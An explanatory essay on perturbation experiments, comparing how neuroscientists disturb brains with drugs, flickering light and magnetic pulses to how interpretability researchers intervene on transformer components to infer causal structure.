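# Perturbing brains and neural networks to find out how they are organised inside

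## What can be learned by disturbing a system

A perturbation experiment is a way of studying a system too complicated to understand by inspection. The experimenter deliberately changes the system's input, one of its parts or its internal state, and measures how the system responds. The change is called the perturbation, and the measured response, such as an animal's choice, a trace of electrical activity or a chatbot's next word, is called the readout. Neuroscientists perturb brains with flickering lights, magnetic pulses, drugs and electric currents, and they also learn from the damage caused by strokes and surgery. Computer scientists perturb artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image generators, by deleting, swapping or adding to the numbers inside them.

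Work of this kind on artificial networks belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers can inspect every number in a network but still need experiments to understand it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns, not what it learns. Millière and Buckner add in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain what the model does in a particular context.

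### Why recordings leave causes open

Suppose a machine has a light sensor that feeds two parts, A and B, and only A is wired to a motor. Whenever the light comes on, A and B become active and the motor turns. Recordings of all three would show them rising and falling together, which is what would happen if A drove the motor, if B drove it, if both did, or if the motor drove B. Recording for longer would not help to distinguish these wirings. Statistical methods can rule out some of them, but only by adding assumptions, such as that no unrecorded part feeds both A and B.

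Now hold A at zero while the light is on, and the motor stops. Hold B at zero and the motor keeps turning. This settles the matter because the sensor no longer sets the value of a part that the experimenter is holding. If the motor still depends on that part's value, the influence must run from the part to the motor. (The reasoning assumes that the experimenter's grip on A touches nothing else, which is easier to arrange in a thought experiment than in a skull.)

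B may even track the motor more closely than A does. If A is noisy and B receives a signal back from the motor, a researcher who ranks parts by correlation will pick the wrong one. Something similar happened in research on how monkeys judge motion. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing as a decision forms, and many researchers thought they accumulated the evidence. The relation between a neuron's firing and the monkey's choice, on a scale from 0.5 (none) to 1 (perfect), averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Katz and colleagues then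 silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP cut it by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The parts of a brain and of a transformer

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when their sum is large enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to other cells. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that number to a study of four brains and argued that the existing data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, averages about 2.6 millimetres thick and has an area of 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives estimates of 16 to 26 billion neurons for it.

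Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the part of the cortex at the very back of the head where signals from the eyes first arrive, through the thalamus, deep in the brain. The signals keep their spatial order, so neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in V1. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It can time brain activity to within milliseconds, but it is poor at locating where a signal began because each electrode picks up the summed activity of very many neurons.

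Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a long list of numbers). This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer of the network. The components of each layer read the stream and compute something from it. They then add the result back to the stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

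The components are of two types, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. An MLP handles one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream at that token and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number. That number scales a fixed vector, which the MLP adds to the stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes this as a key-value store, in which a neuron's input weights are the key and its fixed vector is the value. An MLP neuron has little in common with a biological neuron beyond the name and the general idea of combining many inputs into one output.

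After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these into probabilities for the next token. To follow a choice between two answers, researchers often use the logit difference, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" after "The capital of France is". Because each head adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can subtract one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum at that layer unchanged, although every later layer will then compute from the altered total.

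### Perturb and measure

The phrase "perturb and measure" comes from the neuroscientist Tomáš Paus, who set out the idea in 2005 as a way to study connections between brain regions. Scans show that distant regions become active together, but not whether one influences the other or both follow a third. Paus proposed stimulating one region directly and recording what happened elsewhere. In people, researchers could do this by combining transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse that induces current in the cortex through the skull, with a brain scanner or EEG. Because the experimenter decides when and where the pulse arrives, activity that reliably follows it in another region is an effect of the pulse. The signal may still have passed through several other regions on the way, and the recording may not show which ones.

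Interpretability researchers have a similar method called causal mediation analysis. It treats every attention head, neuron or layer between a network's input and output as a possible mediator, a part through which some of the input's effect passes. The researcher keeps the input the same, changes the state of one mediator and measures how much the output changes, which is called the "indirect effect". In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach. That study used it to score neurons and attention heads.

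Both methods use the same logic but measure different things. Paus's method measures activity in the rest of the brain, which mainly yields evidence about which regions influence which. Mediation analysis measures the network's output, which yields evidence about which parts matter for a given behaviour. A part can matter a great deal for one behaviour and influence few other parts, or the reverse.

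### Four choices in every experiment

Anyone who disturbs a system to study it must choose where to disturb it, how to do it, what to measure and what to compare the measurements with. The dispute over LIP shows that these choices can change the conclusion. Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but spares passing fibres, at the sites that had given the clearest decision signals. The drug silenced a sphere with a radius of roughly 2.5 millimetres. They measured the monkeys' sensitivity and bias in the motion task, and compared drug sessions with baseline sessions. They also ran a task in which the monkeys could freely choose either of two remembered targets. In this second task, the same injections made the animals choose the target on the opposite side less often, an effect of silencing LIP that the motion task had not shown.

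In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, in one hemisphere of four monkeys, and followed the effect trial by trial. In the first hundred trials, all four animals avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue. This bias had almost gone by the five hundredth trial, although the silenced neurons stayed silent, so other neurons must have compensated. Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation and found none, and Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed too many of the relevant cells. The newer result contradicts the claim that LIP plays no part in such decisions. The contrast with MT mostly remains, since silencing LIP had no consistent effect on the animals' sensitivity in either study.

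Disturbing a system involves choosing both how and where to intervene. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* divides interventions on the brain into inhibition, which disables a part, and excitation, which adds activity. In an artificial network, researchers can also replace a part's state with the exact state it had on a different input, which no brain laboratory can do with comparable precision. Single neurons in a network are easy to change, but if the network spreads many concepts over a limited number of neurons, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, a direction that spans many neurons may be a better target.

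The control condition is the choice readers most easily overlook. A TMS pulse makes a click and a tap on the scalp, and Duecker, de Graaf and colleagues (2013), in *Time- and Task-Dependent Non-Neural Effects of Real and Sham TMS*, warn that these can change performance by themselves. Comparing stimulation with no stimulation mixes the effect of the current with the effects of the click and tap. Many studies instead compare it with stimulation of the top of the head, assuming that nothing relevant happens there. But *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* cites a study in which repeated pulses to that spot lowered activity in a large network of other regions. In an artificial network, the experimenter can run the same input with and without the change, and there are no sensory side effects to control for.

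### Five kinds of claim

Researchers draw five kinds of conclusion from such experiments, and the words they use often blur them.

- Involvement: changing the part changes the behaviour. Silencing LIP shifts a monkey's choices, at least for a while.
- Necessity: the behaviour fails without the part. An example is the claim that monkeys cannot judge motion in a patch of the visual field once the MT neurons serving that patch are silent. A loss of 68.5% supports a weaker, graded version of it.
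- Sufficiency: setting the part's state is enough to produce the behaviour in a given context. Adding a certain vector to a chat model's activations can make it refuse a request that it would otherwise have answered.
- Content: the part's state stands for something in particular. An example is the claim that this same vector stands for refusal, or for harmfulness.
- Global organisation: the whole system is coupled or laid out in a certain way. An example is the claim that the cortex of an awake person works as one interacting system and not as a collection of independent generators.

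If a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, it is also involved in that behaviour, because removing a part or setting its state is a way of changing it. But a part can be involved without being necessary or sufficient. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that even a well-established causal effect of brain stimulation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour. Similarly, turning a radio's volume knob changes what a listener hears, but it cannot start the broadcast, and the broadcast continues without the knob.

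A component can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a town has two bridges, either is enough to cross the river and so neither is necessary, whereas a safe that needs two keys can't be opened with only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how interpretability researchers overlook the first possibility when they change some components, see the output change, and report having found *the* mechanism, although other routes through the network might have worked as well. In brains, evidence of necessity has a further weakness, because damage in one place can disrupt a healthy circuit far away. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* also raises the question of whether a region still counts as necessary if the patient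 recovers once the surviving circuits adapt.

The content of a part, meaning what it represents, is harder to establish than any claim about control. A radio's power switch is necessary for the music and, once someone has tuned the set, sufficient for it, but the switch's position represents nothing in the tune. Recording a system's activity does not establish content either. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They report that mainstream philosophical theories require a representing state to carry information about a thing, to influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and to belong to a system that can get the thing wrong. On that account, a part with content must be involved in behaviour but need not be necessary for it, because a second part may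 do the same job.

Even when steering succeeds, Joshi and colleagues note, the added vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not use when left alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes more generally that an intervention can succeed as a manipulation without confirming the researcher's interpretation of the undisturbed computation.

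Claims about a system's global organisation are also separate from claims about what its parts do. A full list of necessary parts would not show whether they interact closely or run side by side, and evidence of close interaction would not show what any of them does. The most direct test of coupling is to disturb the system and watch the effect spread, because two regions that share an input can look coupled when merely observed, even if they are not. Yet *Consciousness and complexity* found in its literature search that the vast majority of studies, 159 of them, relied on observation.

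Published papers do not reliably distinguish these claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited 10 interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could read about half of them as claiming more than the method supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. In a typical case, an experiment swaps an activation and the output shifts, which is evidence that the component is involved, but the paper reports that the component "encodes" something, which is a claim about content.

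## Flickering light and the layout of the visual cortex

Flickering light perturbs the brain through its normal sensory input. A person sits with closed eyes in front of a bright lamp that flashes about ten times a second, and within seconds almost everyone starts to see geometric patterns that drift, rotate and change. The lamp lights the eyelids evenly, so the light itself contains no shapes, and any pattern the person sees must come from the visual system. If researchers can work out which brain activity corresponds to the patterns, the person's report becomes evidence about how the visual cortex maps the visual field and how its neurons influence their neighbours.

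The effect has been known for two centuries. Jan Purkinje described it in 1819 after waving his spread fingers between a bright light and his closed eyes. David Brewster, the inventor of the kaleidoscope, saw coloured patterns as he rushed past a sunlit fence with his eyes shut. Billock and Tsou (2012), in *Elementary Visual Hallucinations and Their Relationships to Neural Pattern-Forming Mechanisms*, retell both stories and recommend a fast drive through a sunlit forest to passengers who want to see for themselves. (People with photosensitive epilepsy should decline, since flicker can trigger seizures.)

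### Klüver's forms

The psychologist Heinrich Klüver compared reports of drug hallucinations and found that most fell into four groups: lattices such as honeycombs, cobwebs, spirals, and rings and rays, whose three-dimensional versions look like tunnels and funnels. He noticed that the same forms occur without drugs. Billock and Tsou list migraine, epilepsy, partial loss of sight and pressure on both eyes at once among the other triggers. These triggers have little in common except that they act on the visual system, which is a good reason to look there for the origin of the forms.

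Flicker also produces percepts outside Klüver's list. People report blobs, zigzags and something like television static, and occasionally a face or a whole scene. The theory below deals with the regular patterns and explains much less about the rest.

### From the eye to the cortex

The retina maps onto V1 in an orderly way, but the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than an equal area at the edge of vision. At r degrees from the centre, one degree of the visual field covers roughly c/(r + a) millimetres of cortex, where c and a are constants. Adding up these distances from the centre outwards gives a logarithm, so a point's position along one axis of the cortex is about c ln r when r is much larger than a.

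The other axis follows from the same formula if the magnification is equal in all directions. At distance r from the centre of gaze, a small turn dθ around the centre covers r dθ degrees of the visual field. Multiplying by the magnification c/r gives c dθ, so position along the second axis is cθ. The map turns circles around the centre of gaze into parallel straight lines, and rays from the centre into straight lines at right angles to them. Billock and Tsou consider this a good approximation more than one degree from the centre.

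There is also evidence for the map that doesn't come from hallucinations. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues gave a macaque radioactive glucose, which active neurons take up, and showed one of its eyes a flickering web of rays and logarithmically spaced circles for half an hour. They then pressed the animal's visual cortex against a photographic plate, where the web appeared as a nearly rectangular grid. Brain scans later showed the same transformation in people.

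Now suppose that parallel stripes of activity form on the cortex for some internal reason. In the coordinates of the visual field, their strength is

cos(k₁ ln r + k₂ θ)

where k₁ and k₂ set the spacing and tilt of the stripes. The person should see brightness wherever the expression in brackets is a multiple of 2π. If k₂ is zero, only the distance r matters and the pattern consists of rings. If k₁ is zero, only the angle matters and it consists of rays. Any other combination gives spirals.

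As an example, take stripes of one fixed spacing, with k₁² + k₂² = 100, and place a bright line two degrees from the centre of gaze. Tilting the stripes then gives these patterns:

| k₁ | k₂ | Pattern in the visual field |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Rings, each 1.87 times as wide as the last, at 2°, 3.7°, 7.0° and 13.2° from the centre |
| 0 | 10 | Ten rays, 36° apart |
| 6 | 8 | A spiral with eight arms, which cross any one ray at 2°, 5.7° and 16.2° |

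The factor of 1.87 is e^(2π/10), and the spiral's factor of 2.85 is e^(2π/6). Rays, spirals and rings look different but correspond to the same stripes at different tilts. If the stripes slowly turn, rays should twist into a spiral that tightens until it becomes a set of rings. If the stripes slide sideways, rays should rotate and rings should expand or contract. Lattices need several sets of stripes at once. For example, three sets at 60° to one another add up to a honeycomb.

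### How even activity breaks into stripes

The map explains what stripes would look like but gives no reason for stripes to appear. In 1979 Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan supplied one. Their model treats the cortex as a continuous sheet with two kinds of neurons, excitatory ones (E), which raise the activity of their targets, and inhibitory ones (I), which lower it:

dE/dt = −E + S(a[E] − b[I] + input)

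dI/dt = −I + S(c[E] − d[I] + input)

The square brackets stand for activity blurred over a neighbourhood, because each neuron adds up signals from others nearby. The letters a to d are connection strengths, and this c is unrelated to the c in the map. S is an S-shaped curve that converts total input into firing. The crucial assumption is that inhibition reaches further than excitation.

How far the connections spread affects whether a faint ripple in otherwise even activity grows or fades. *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* (Pearson, Chiou and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of this family in which the connections spread as bell curves, with widths of 0.8 millimetres for excitation and 2 millimetres for inhibition. Both kinds of connection blur a ripple that repeats every millimetre so much that almost nothing is left to sustain it. Blurring does not weaken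 an increase that is the same everywhere, but inhibition can suppress it. A ripple that repeats every 4 millimetres keeps 67% of its height in the excitatory signal but only 8% in the inhibitory one. It can grow because its peaks excite themselves, while the inhibition they cause spreads across peaks and troughs alike.

When excitation is low, activity leaks away faster than this feedback can build it up, and every ripple fades. As excitation rises across the sheet, ripples of one intermediate spacing start to grow before any others. The even state is then unstable, and the slightest irregularity sets off a pattern. Peaks of activity suppress the tissue beside them, which stops inhibiting the tissue farther out, and new peaks form there. The ripples stop growing when activity reaches the flat part of the S-shaped curve.

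The equations fix the spacing of the stripes but not their direction. If connections depend only on distance, stripes at every tilt grow equally fast, and which ones prevail is random. The same mechanism then produces rings, rays and spirals. The spacing is at least plausible. Billock and Tsou put the finest reported rays at about 15 for each half of the visual field. Spread over roughly 60 millimetres of V1, that gives 2 millimetres for each ray and 2 for each gap. Each is about as wide as a hypercolumn, a repeating unit of V1 that contains neurons for all edge orientations.

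Drugs could push the cortex past the critical point by changing the connection strengths, and light could do so through the input term. If so, their effects should add up. They appear to, since people on a dose of mescaline too small to cause hallucinations saw mescaline-like patterns as soon as a light flickered. The result fits the model, but most theories in which excitability matters would predict something similar.

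Paul Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues extended the model in 2001 to include the orientation preferences of V1 neurons. All neurons within a hypercolumn influence one another, and connections between hypercolumns join neurons that prefer the same orientation. The tilt of the stripes still determines the overall shape of the percept, but the preferences of the active neurons add a texture of short lines. The extended model reproduces some of the more detailed hallucinations that people have drawn, such as a spiral filled with a lattice.

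### Adding the flashes

Visual neurons respond weakly to steady, even light, so a lamp has to flicker to drive them. In *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes*, Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout (2011) modelled how regular flashes affect a sheet of this kind. They chose settings at which the sheet is stable without flashes, but a disturbance causes oscillations of about 13 Hz that die away. They then varied the rate and strength of the flashes and found patterns in two separate ranges.

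A faint ripple is multiplied by some number from one flash to the next. If the number is between −1 and 1, the ripple fades. If it is larger than 1, the ripple grows and repeats with every flash, as happened in the model at 9.1 Hz. If it is below −1, the ripple also grows, but its peaks and troughs swap places at each flash, so the pattern repeats every two flashes. This happened in the model at 18.2 Hz, where each patch of the sheet fired on every second flash and neighbouring stripes alternated.

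The slower flashes nearly always produced hexagons, and the faster ones produced stripes. Rule and colleagues trace the difference to symmetry. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the strengths of three sets of stripes at 60° to one another. Close to the point where patterns first appear, each strength changes according to an equation of the form

dz₁/dt = μz₁ + q z̄₂z̄₃ − z₁(α|z₁|² + β|z₂|² + β|z₃|²)

Here μ measures how far the system is past the critical point, and the bars denote complex conjugates, which account for the positions of the stripes. The term with q lets two sets of stripes reinforce the third, which favours hexagons. But at the faster rate, the pattern turns into its negative from one flash to the next, and the same equation must hold for both. Changing the sign of every z changes the sign of every term except the one with q, so q must be zero. Whether the system then settles into stripes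 depends on the shape of S, and in the simulations it always did.

The data only partly support this argument. One study that Rule and colleagues cite found honeycombs and rectangles at 10 Hz, and spirals, rays and lines at 20 to 30 Hz, much as the model predicts. But a larger study, with about 3,000 reports, found honeycombs most common near 15 Hz and rectangular lattices near 30 Hz. In *A bidirectional link between brain oscillations and geometric patterns* (2015), the flicker rates that favoured rays were below 10 Hz, where the model nearly always produces hexagons. The model also makes patterns coarser as the flicker speeds up within each range, but the only observer to report on this, John Smythies in 1960, saw the reverse. Some of the disagreement may arise because studies differ in their lamps and in whether the eyes are open.

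### Does the rhythm matter?

If flicker works by resonance, the timing of the flashes should matter as well as their number. Amaya, Behrens and colleagues tested this in *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena* (2023). Twenty volunteers sat with closed eyes in front of a lamp flashing at 3, 8, 10 or 18 Hz. At each rate the flashes came in one of three forms: evenly spaced, moderately irregular, or in close pairs separated by highly irregular gaps. All twelve conditions delivered 300 milliseconds of light per second. The conditions came in random order and lasted two minutes each, and the volunteers then rated what they had seen on scales from 0 to 100. They repeated the session within a week.

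Regular flicker at 10 Hz gave the strongest patterns and the most movement. Ratings of simple hallucinations were higher at 8, 10 and 18 Hz than at 3 Hz. They fell when the flashes became irregular and fell further with the irregular pairs, most of all at 10 Hz. Ratings of blobs and television static depended on neither rate nor rhythm in the more cautious of the two statistical tests. The contrast suggests that irregular flicker weakened the geometric patterns in particular, rather than making people give lower ratings overall.

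The pairs are an imperfect control because, at 10 Hz, only 10 milliseconds of darkness separated the two flashes of a pair. The visual system may have treated them as one long flash and so received about half as many events. The moderately irregular flicker does not have this problem, and it also lowered the ratings. Expectation may also have affected the ratings, since most volunteers could presumably tell steady from irregular flicker and recruitment favoured people who had used such lamps for recreation.

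Amaya and colleagues suggest that regular flashes pull the brain's own rhythms into step, a process called entrainment, but they did not record brain activity. Irregular flicker still produced patterns, though weaker ones, and Smythies had reported that random flicker worked well. Rhythm clearly helps, but the experiment does not show that resonance is necessary. It also cannot test the prediction about hexagons and stripes, because its scale for Klüver's forms averaged spirals, cobwebs, rings and grids.

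### A hallucination confined to a ring

Hallucinations that fill the visual field and change several times a second are hard to measure. Pearson and colleagues simplified them by flickering only a thin white ring on a black screen. People saw pale grey blobs that travelled around the ring, first one way and then the other. To measure the strength of these hallucinations, the researchers placed a second ring, containing real grey blobs, inside the first and asked whether the real blobs had more or less contrast than the hallucinated ones. Across two experiments with 28 and 24 people, the real blobs needed the most contrast to match the hallucinated ones when the ring flickered at about 11 Hz.

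One experiment tested whether the patterns could come from the retina alone. Twenty people looked through mirrors that showed a separate ring to each eye, both flickering at 2.5 Hz. When the rings flashed alternately, each retina still received 2.5 flashes a second, but any neuron that combines input from both eyes received 5. That is closer to 11 Hz, so if such neurons produce the blobs, the blobs should look stronger, and they did. When each ring flickered at 21 Hz, alternation moved the combined rate further from 11 Hz, and the blobs looked weaker. Retinal after-images cannot explain this reversal. Signals from the two eyes first converge on single neurons in the cortex, so the patterns must depend on processing there or beyond.

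That result comes from comparing conditions and doesn't depend on a model of stripes. Pearson and colleagues estimated the blobs' speed across the cortex at 5.6 centimetres per second by timing them over half a turn and converting the distance with a published map of human V1. This estimate, however, is correct only if the blobs arise in V1, an assumption built into the conversion.

The team also adapted the flicker model to a ring of tissue. Flashes at 11 Hz produced a standing wave, in which peaks and troughs swap places without travelling. Such a wave contains equal leftward and rightward motion. When the researchers used it as input to two competing groups of simulated motion detectors, the winner kept switching, much as the blobs keep reversing. The model thus explains the reversals but not the best flicker rate, because its builders tuned its natural frequency to 5.5 Hz so that it would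 respond well at 11 Hz.

### Real patterns that bias imaginary ones

If chance selects the direction of the stripes, a small outside influence should be enough to set it. In a pan of heated fluid, where warm and cool currents also form parallel rolls, a single injected line can set the direction of the whole pattern. Billock and Tsou tried the equivalent in vision, in experiments published in 2007. They placed a small real pattern of rings or rays in the middle of an even, flickering field and expected the hallucination to grow outwards from it.

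People instead saw rotating rays when light flickered around real rings, and pulsating rings when it flickered around real rays. Rings and rays map onto the cortex as stripes at right angles to each other, so the illusory stripes ran perpendicular to the real ones. Rays were also easier to see than rings, and rings easier than spirals.

Both findings count against the simplest version of the theory, in which connections depend only on distance and every tilt is equally likely. Billock and Tsou suggest that networks tuned to different stripe directions might inhibit one another over long distances. This could explain the findings, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The explanation could also lie outside V1, because some neurons in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, respond selectively to rings and rays. The experiment is still one of the most informative in this field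 because it shows that what people see can contradict a model as well as illustrate it.

### Looking for the stripes directly

Brain scans taken during flicker have so far mostly suggested that the patterns arise outside V1. In 2008 Dominic ffytche found that activity during flicker hallucinations rose most around V4, with no particular rise in V1. Rule and colleagues reply that their model predicts no overall rise in V1. In the model, some stripes become more active while others become less active, and they swap about ten times a second. The stripes are too fine for the scanner to separate. This reply is fair, but it means that an ordinary scan can hardly provide evidence against the model.

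In *Thalamocortical interactions reflecting the intensity of flicker light–induced visual hallucinatory phenomena*, Amaya, Nierhaus and Schmidt (2025) scanned 20 people during regular 10 Hz flicker and during irregular pairs of flashes. Regular flicker produced more activity in higher visual areas, including regions that respond to orientation and shape. It also strengthened the correlation between those areas and the ventroanterior nuclei, a part of the thalamus that receives no direct input from the eyes. The more intense a person's hallucinations, the stronger this correlation was.

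There is little evidence of an anatomical connection between these nuclei and the visual cortex, so a third structure may link them. The paper also acknowledges that the rhythm of the light could have caused the brain changes whether or not anyone hallucinated. Higher areas could be generating the patterns, or responding to patterns V1 has already produced, as they would to a real picture.

*A bidirectional link between brain oscillations and geometric patterns* reports that flicker below 10 Hz favoured rays and flicker at 10 to 20 Hz favoured spirals. People then viewed still pictures of rays and spirals without flicker, and their EEG activity increased in the matching frequency range. A purely retinal effect of flashing light would not predict this. But EEG blurs activity over large areas of cortex, so the result links shapes to rhythms without showing how the activity is arranged.

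Researchers can look much more closely at the cortex in animals by using widefield imaging, in which a camera films fluorescent signals from a large area of exposed cortex at once. *Widefield imaging of rapid pan-cortical voltage dynamics* describes a fluorescent protein fast enough to show the visual cortex of awake mice following flicker from 20 to 60 Hz. An evenly lit sheet of neurons could follow flicker by pulsing as a whole, without forming a spatial pattern. In *Spatiotemporal resonance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Gulbinaite and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern by imaging awake mice during flicker at many rates. They found standing waves in the visual cortex, with the strongest responses at about 8, 15 and 33 Hz.

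These recordings are the most direct support so far for the idea that flicker can organise cortical activity in space, but they give less support to the specific mechanism proposed by Rule and colleagues. The waves matched a simple linear wave equation confined to the visual cortex, which suggests that travelling waves meet the edges of the area and combine, like ripples in a basin. In that case the borders of the area help to set the pattern, whereas in the model of Rule and colleagues the spacing depends on how far excitation and inhibition reach. The recordings also do not show what the mice saw, if they saw anything beyond a flickering light.

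### Many circuits, one pattern

Inferring brain activity from a percept requires several assumptions, some much safer than others. Inferring cortical stripes from perceived rings relies on the logarithmic map. The percept alone is equally consistent with rings of activity in a cortex whose map is undistorted. The macaque experiment rules that out for V1. In an area with a coarser or different map, the same percept would imply a different pattern of activity.

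The inference from stripes to a particular circuit is much weaker, because Billock and Tsou describe several models that would give similar percepts. Either raising excitation or lowering inhibition can produce stripes. Some networks produce spiral waves that rotate on the cortex itself, and a person might be unable to distinguish these from the spirals that slanted stripes create. Networks of excitatory cells with time delays can also produce similar percepts. Even the two flicker models differ in ways that can't be inferred from the percept. The 2011 model has a natural frequency of 13 Hz and, in its main version, sends the flashes only to excitatory cells, while the 2016 model has a natural frequency of 5.5 Hz and sends them equally to excitatory and inhibitory cells.

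This is because, as Rule and colleagues point out, the form of the equation for z₁, z₂ and z₃ depends on the geometry and symmetry of the system, whatever the system is made of. Equations of the same kind describe heated fluids and shaken layers of sand. The details of the cortex affect only a few numbers in the equation, such as μ, q, α and β, and very different circuits can have the same values. A regular pattern is therefore decent evidence that some local activity reinforces itself while suppressing its surroundings, and that no direction is strongly favoured, but we can learn little from it about which cells or connections are responsible.

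Flicker also doesn't show that V1 is necessary for the percept, because the light drives the whole visual pathway at once. Billock and Tsou propose briefly disabling V4, for instance with TMS, and asking whether people still see rings and rays. If the patterns survived unchanged, that would suggest V4 receives patterns made elsewhere. If they disappeared, V4 might be generating them, or it might only be needed for a person to see what V1 had produced.

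## Magnetic pulses to the brain

Unlike flicker, TMS lets the experimenter choose where in the cortex the disturbance starts. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. Some researchers deliver the pulse while a person is doing a task to find out whether disturbing a region at a given moment changes performance. Others record the brain's activity after the pulse to find out where that activity spreads.

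### From coil to cortex

The stimulator sends a current of about 5,000 amperes through the coil for a few hundred microseconds. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, give a typical field of 1 to 3 tesla, similar to that of a hospital MRI scanner, and a rise time of 50 to 100 microseconds. The fast rise is essential, because a changing magnetic field induces an electric field. If a uniform magnetic field B changes throughout a circular region, the electric field at distance r from the centre is

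E = (r/2) × dB/dt

A magnetic field that reaches 1 tesla in 100 microseconds changes at 10,000 tesla per second. Two centimetres from the centre, this induces an electric field of 100 volts per metre, about the strength Ziemann and colleagues consider necessary for a clear local response in the EEG. Real coils produce uneven fields and heads vary in shape, so careful laboratories calculate the electric field from a scan of each person's head.

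The electric field changes the voltage across the membranes of nerve fibres and makes many of them fire together. The field weakens quickly with depth and approaches zero towards the centre of the head, so TMS acts mainly on the outer cortex. The usual figure-of-eight coil produces a field that stays above half its maximum over about 8 to 12 square centimetres and down to a depth of 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres. For a round coil, that area is 50 to 70 square centimetres. Based on the earlier estimates of cortical area and neuron numbers, ten square centimetres of cortex contain roughly 100 million neurons.

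Far fewer neurons may fire in direct response to the pulse. In recordings from monkeys that Ziemann and colleagues describe, neurons 2 millimetres or more from the centre of stimulation showed no significant burst of firing, although their firing rates began to oscillate. The pulse still disturbs a mixed population of cells, and the experimenter can't target only those that do a particular job.

### Interrupting a task

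In 1989 Vahe Amassian and colleagues showed that whether a magnetic pulse disrupts vision depends on its timing. *Visual masking by transcranial magnetic stimulation in the first 80 milliseconds* (Kammer, 2008) describes the experiment. The researchers flashed three letters on a screen, at a contrast so low that people could only just read them, and gave one strong pulse over the back of the head between 0 and 200 milliseconds later. Immediate pulses had no effect on reading. People began to miss letters when the pulse came about 60 milliseconds after the flash, and at 100 milliseconds they could not identify any. By about 120 milliseconds, the pulse no longer had an effect.

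Researchers call this use of TMS a "virtual lesion". Unlike a permanent lesion, it lets them compare a person with and without the disturbance within minutes. It also leaves other regions little time to compensate. When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced area LIP in monkeys, regions outside LIP seem to have compensated.

Varying the delay also partly controls for the click and the tap on the scalp. These accompany the pulse at every delay, so they cannot easily explain why the letters disappear at one delay and not at another. The control is only partial because the effects of the click and tap can also depend on timing. In *Pre-Stimulus Sham TMS Facilitates Target Detection*, Duecker and Sack (2013) found that people responded faster to a visual target when a sham pulse, which clicks without stimulating the brain, came shortly before it.

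Amassian's group then showed people the letters, followed 100 milliseconds later by a high-contrast pattern that normally makes them unreadable. A well-timed pulse after the pattern made the letters readable again, presumably because it disrupted the processing of the pattern. This result is hard to explain by distraction. Other evidence ties the effect to the map in the visual cortex. In *Manifestation of scotomas created by transcranial magnetic stimulation of human visual cortex* (1999), people saw a large pattern and then received a pulse, which made a gap appear in the pattern. When the researchers moved the coil, the gap moved as the map predicts.

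The effect of a pulse outlasts the pulse, so the letter task does not establish that the visual cortex processes the letters at 100 milliseconds. When Beckers and Hömberg repeated the task, moderate pulses lowered scores at delays of 80 and 100 milliseconds, but stronger ones already did so at 40. In an experiment by Kammer's own group, strong pulses slightly impaired two of four people even when delivered 50 milliseconds before the object appeared. Kammer estimates that the disturbance from a strong pulse lasts 40 to 100 milliseconds.

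When a pulse has an effect also depends on how the circuit reacts to it. *Spike suppression in a local cortical circuit induced by transcranial magnetic stimulation* simulated a circuit in which a pulse reduced firing only if it came within a limited period after the input arrived. The period when a region is vulnerable to a pulse may therefore differ from the period when the task depends on that region.

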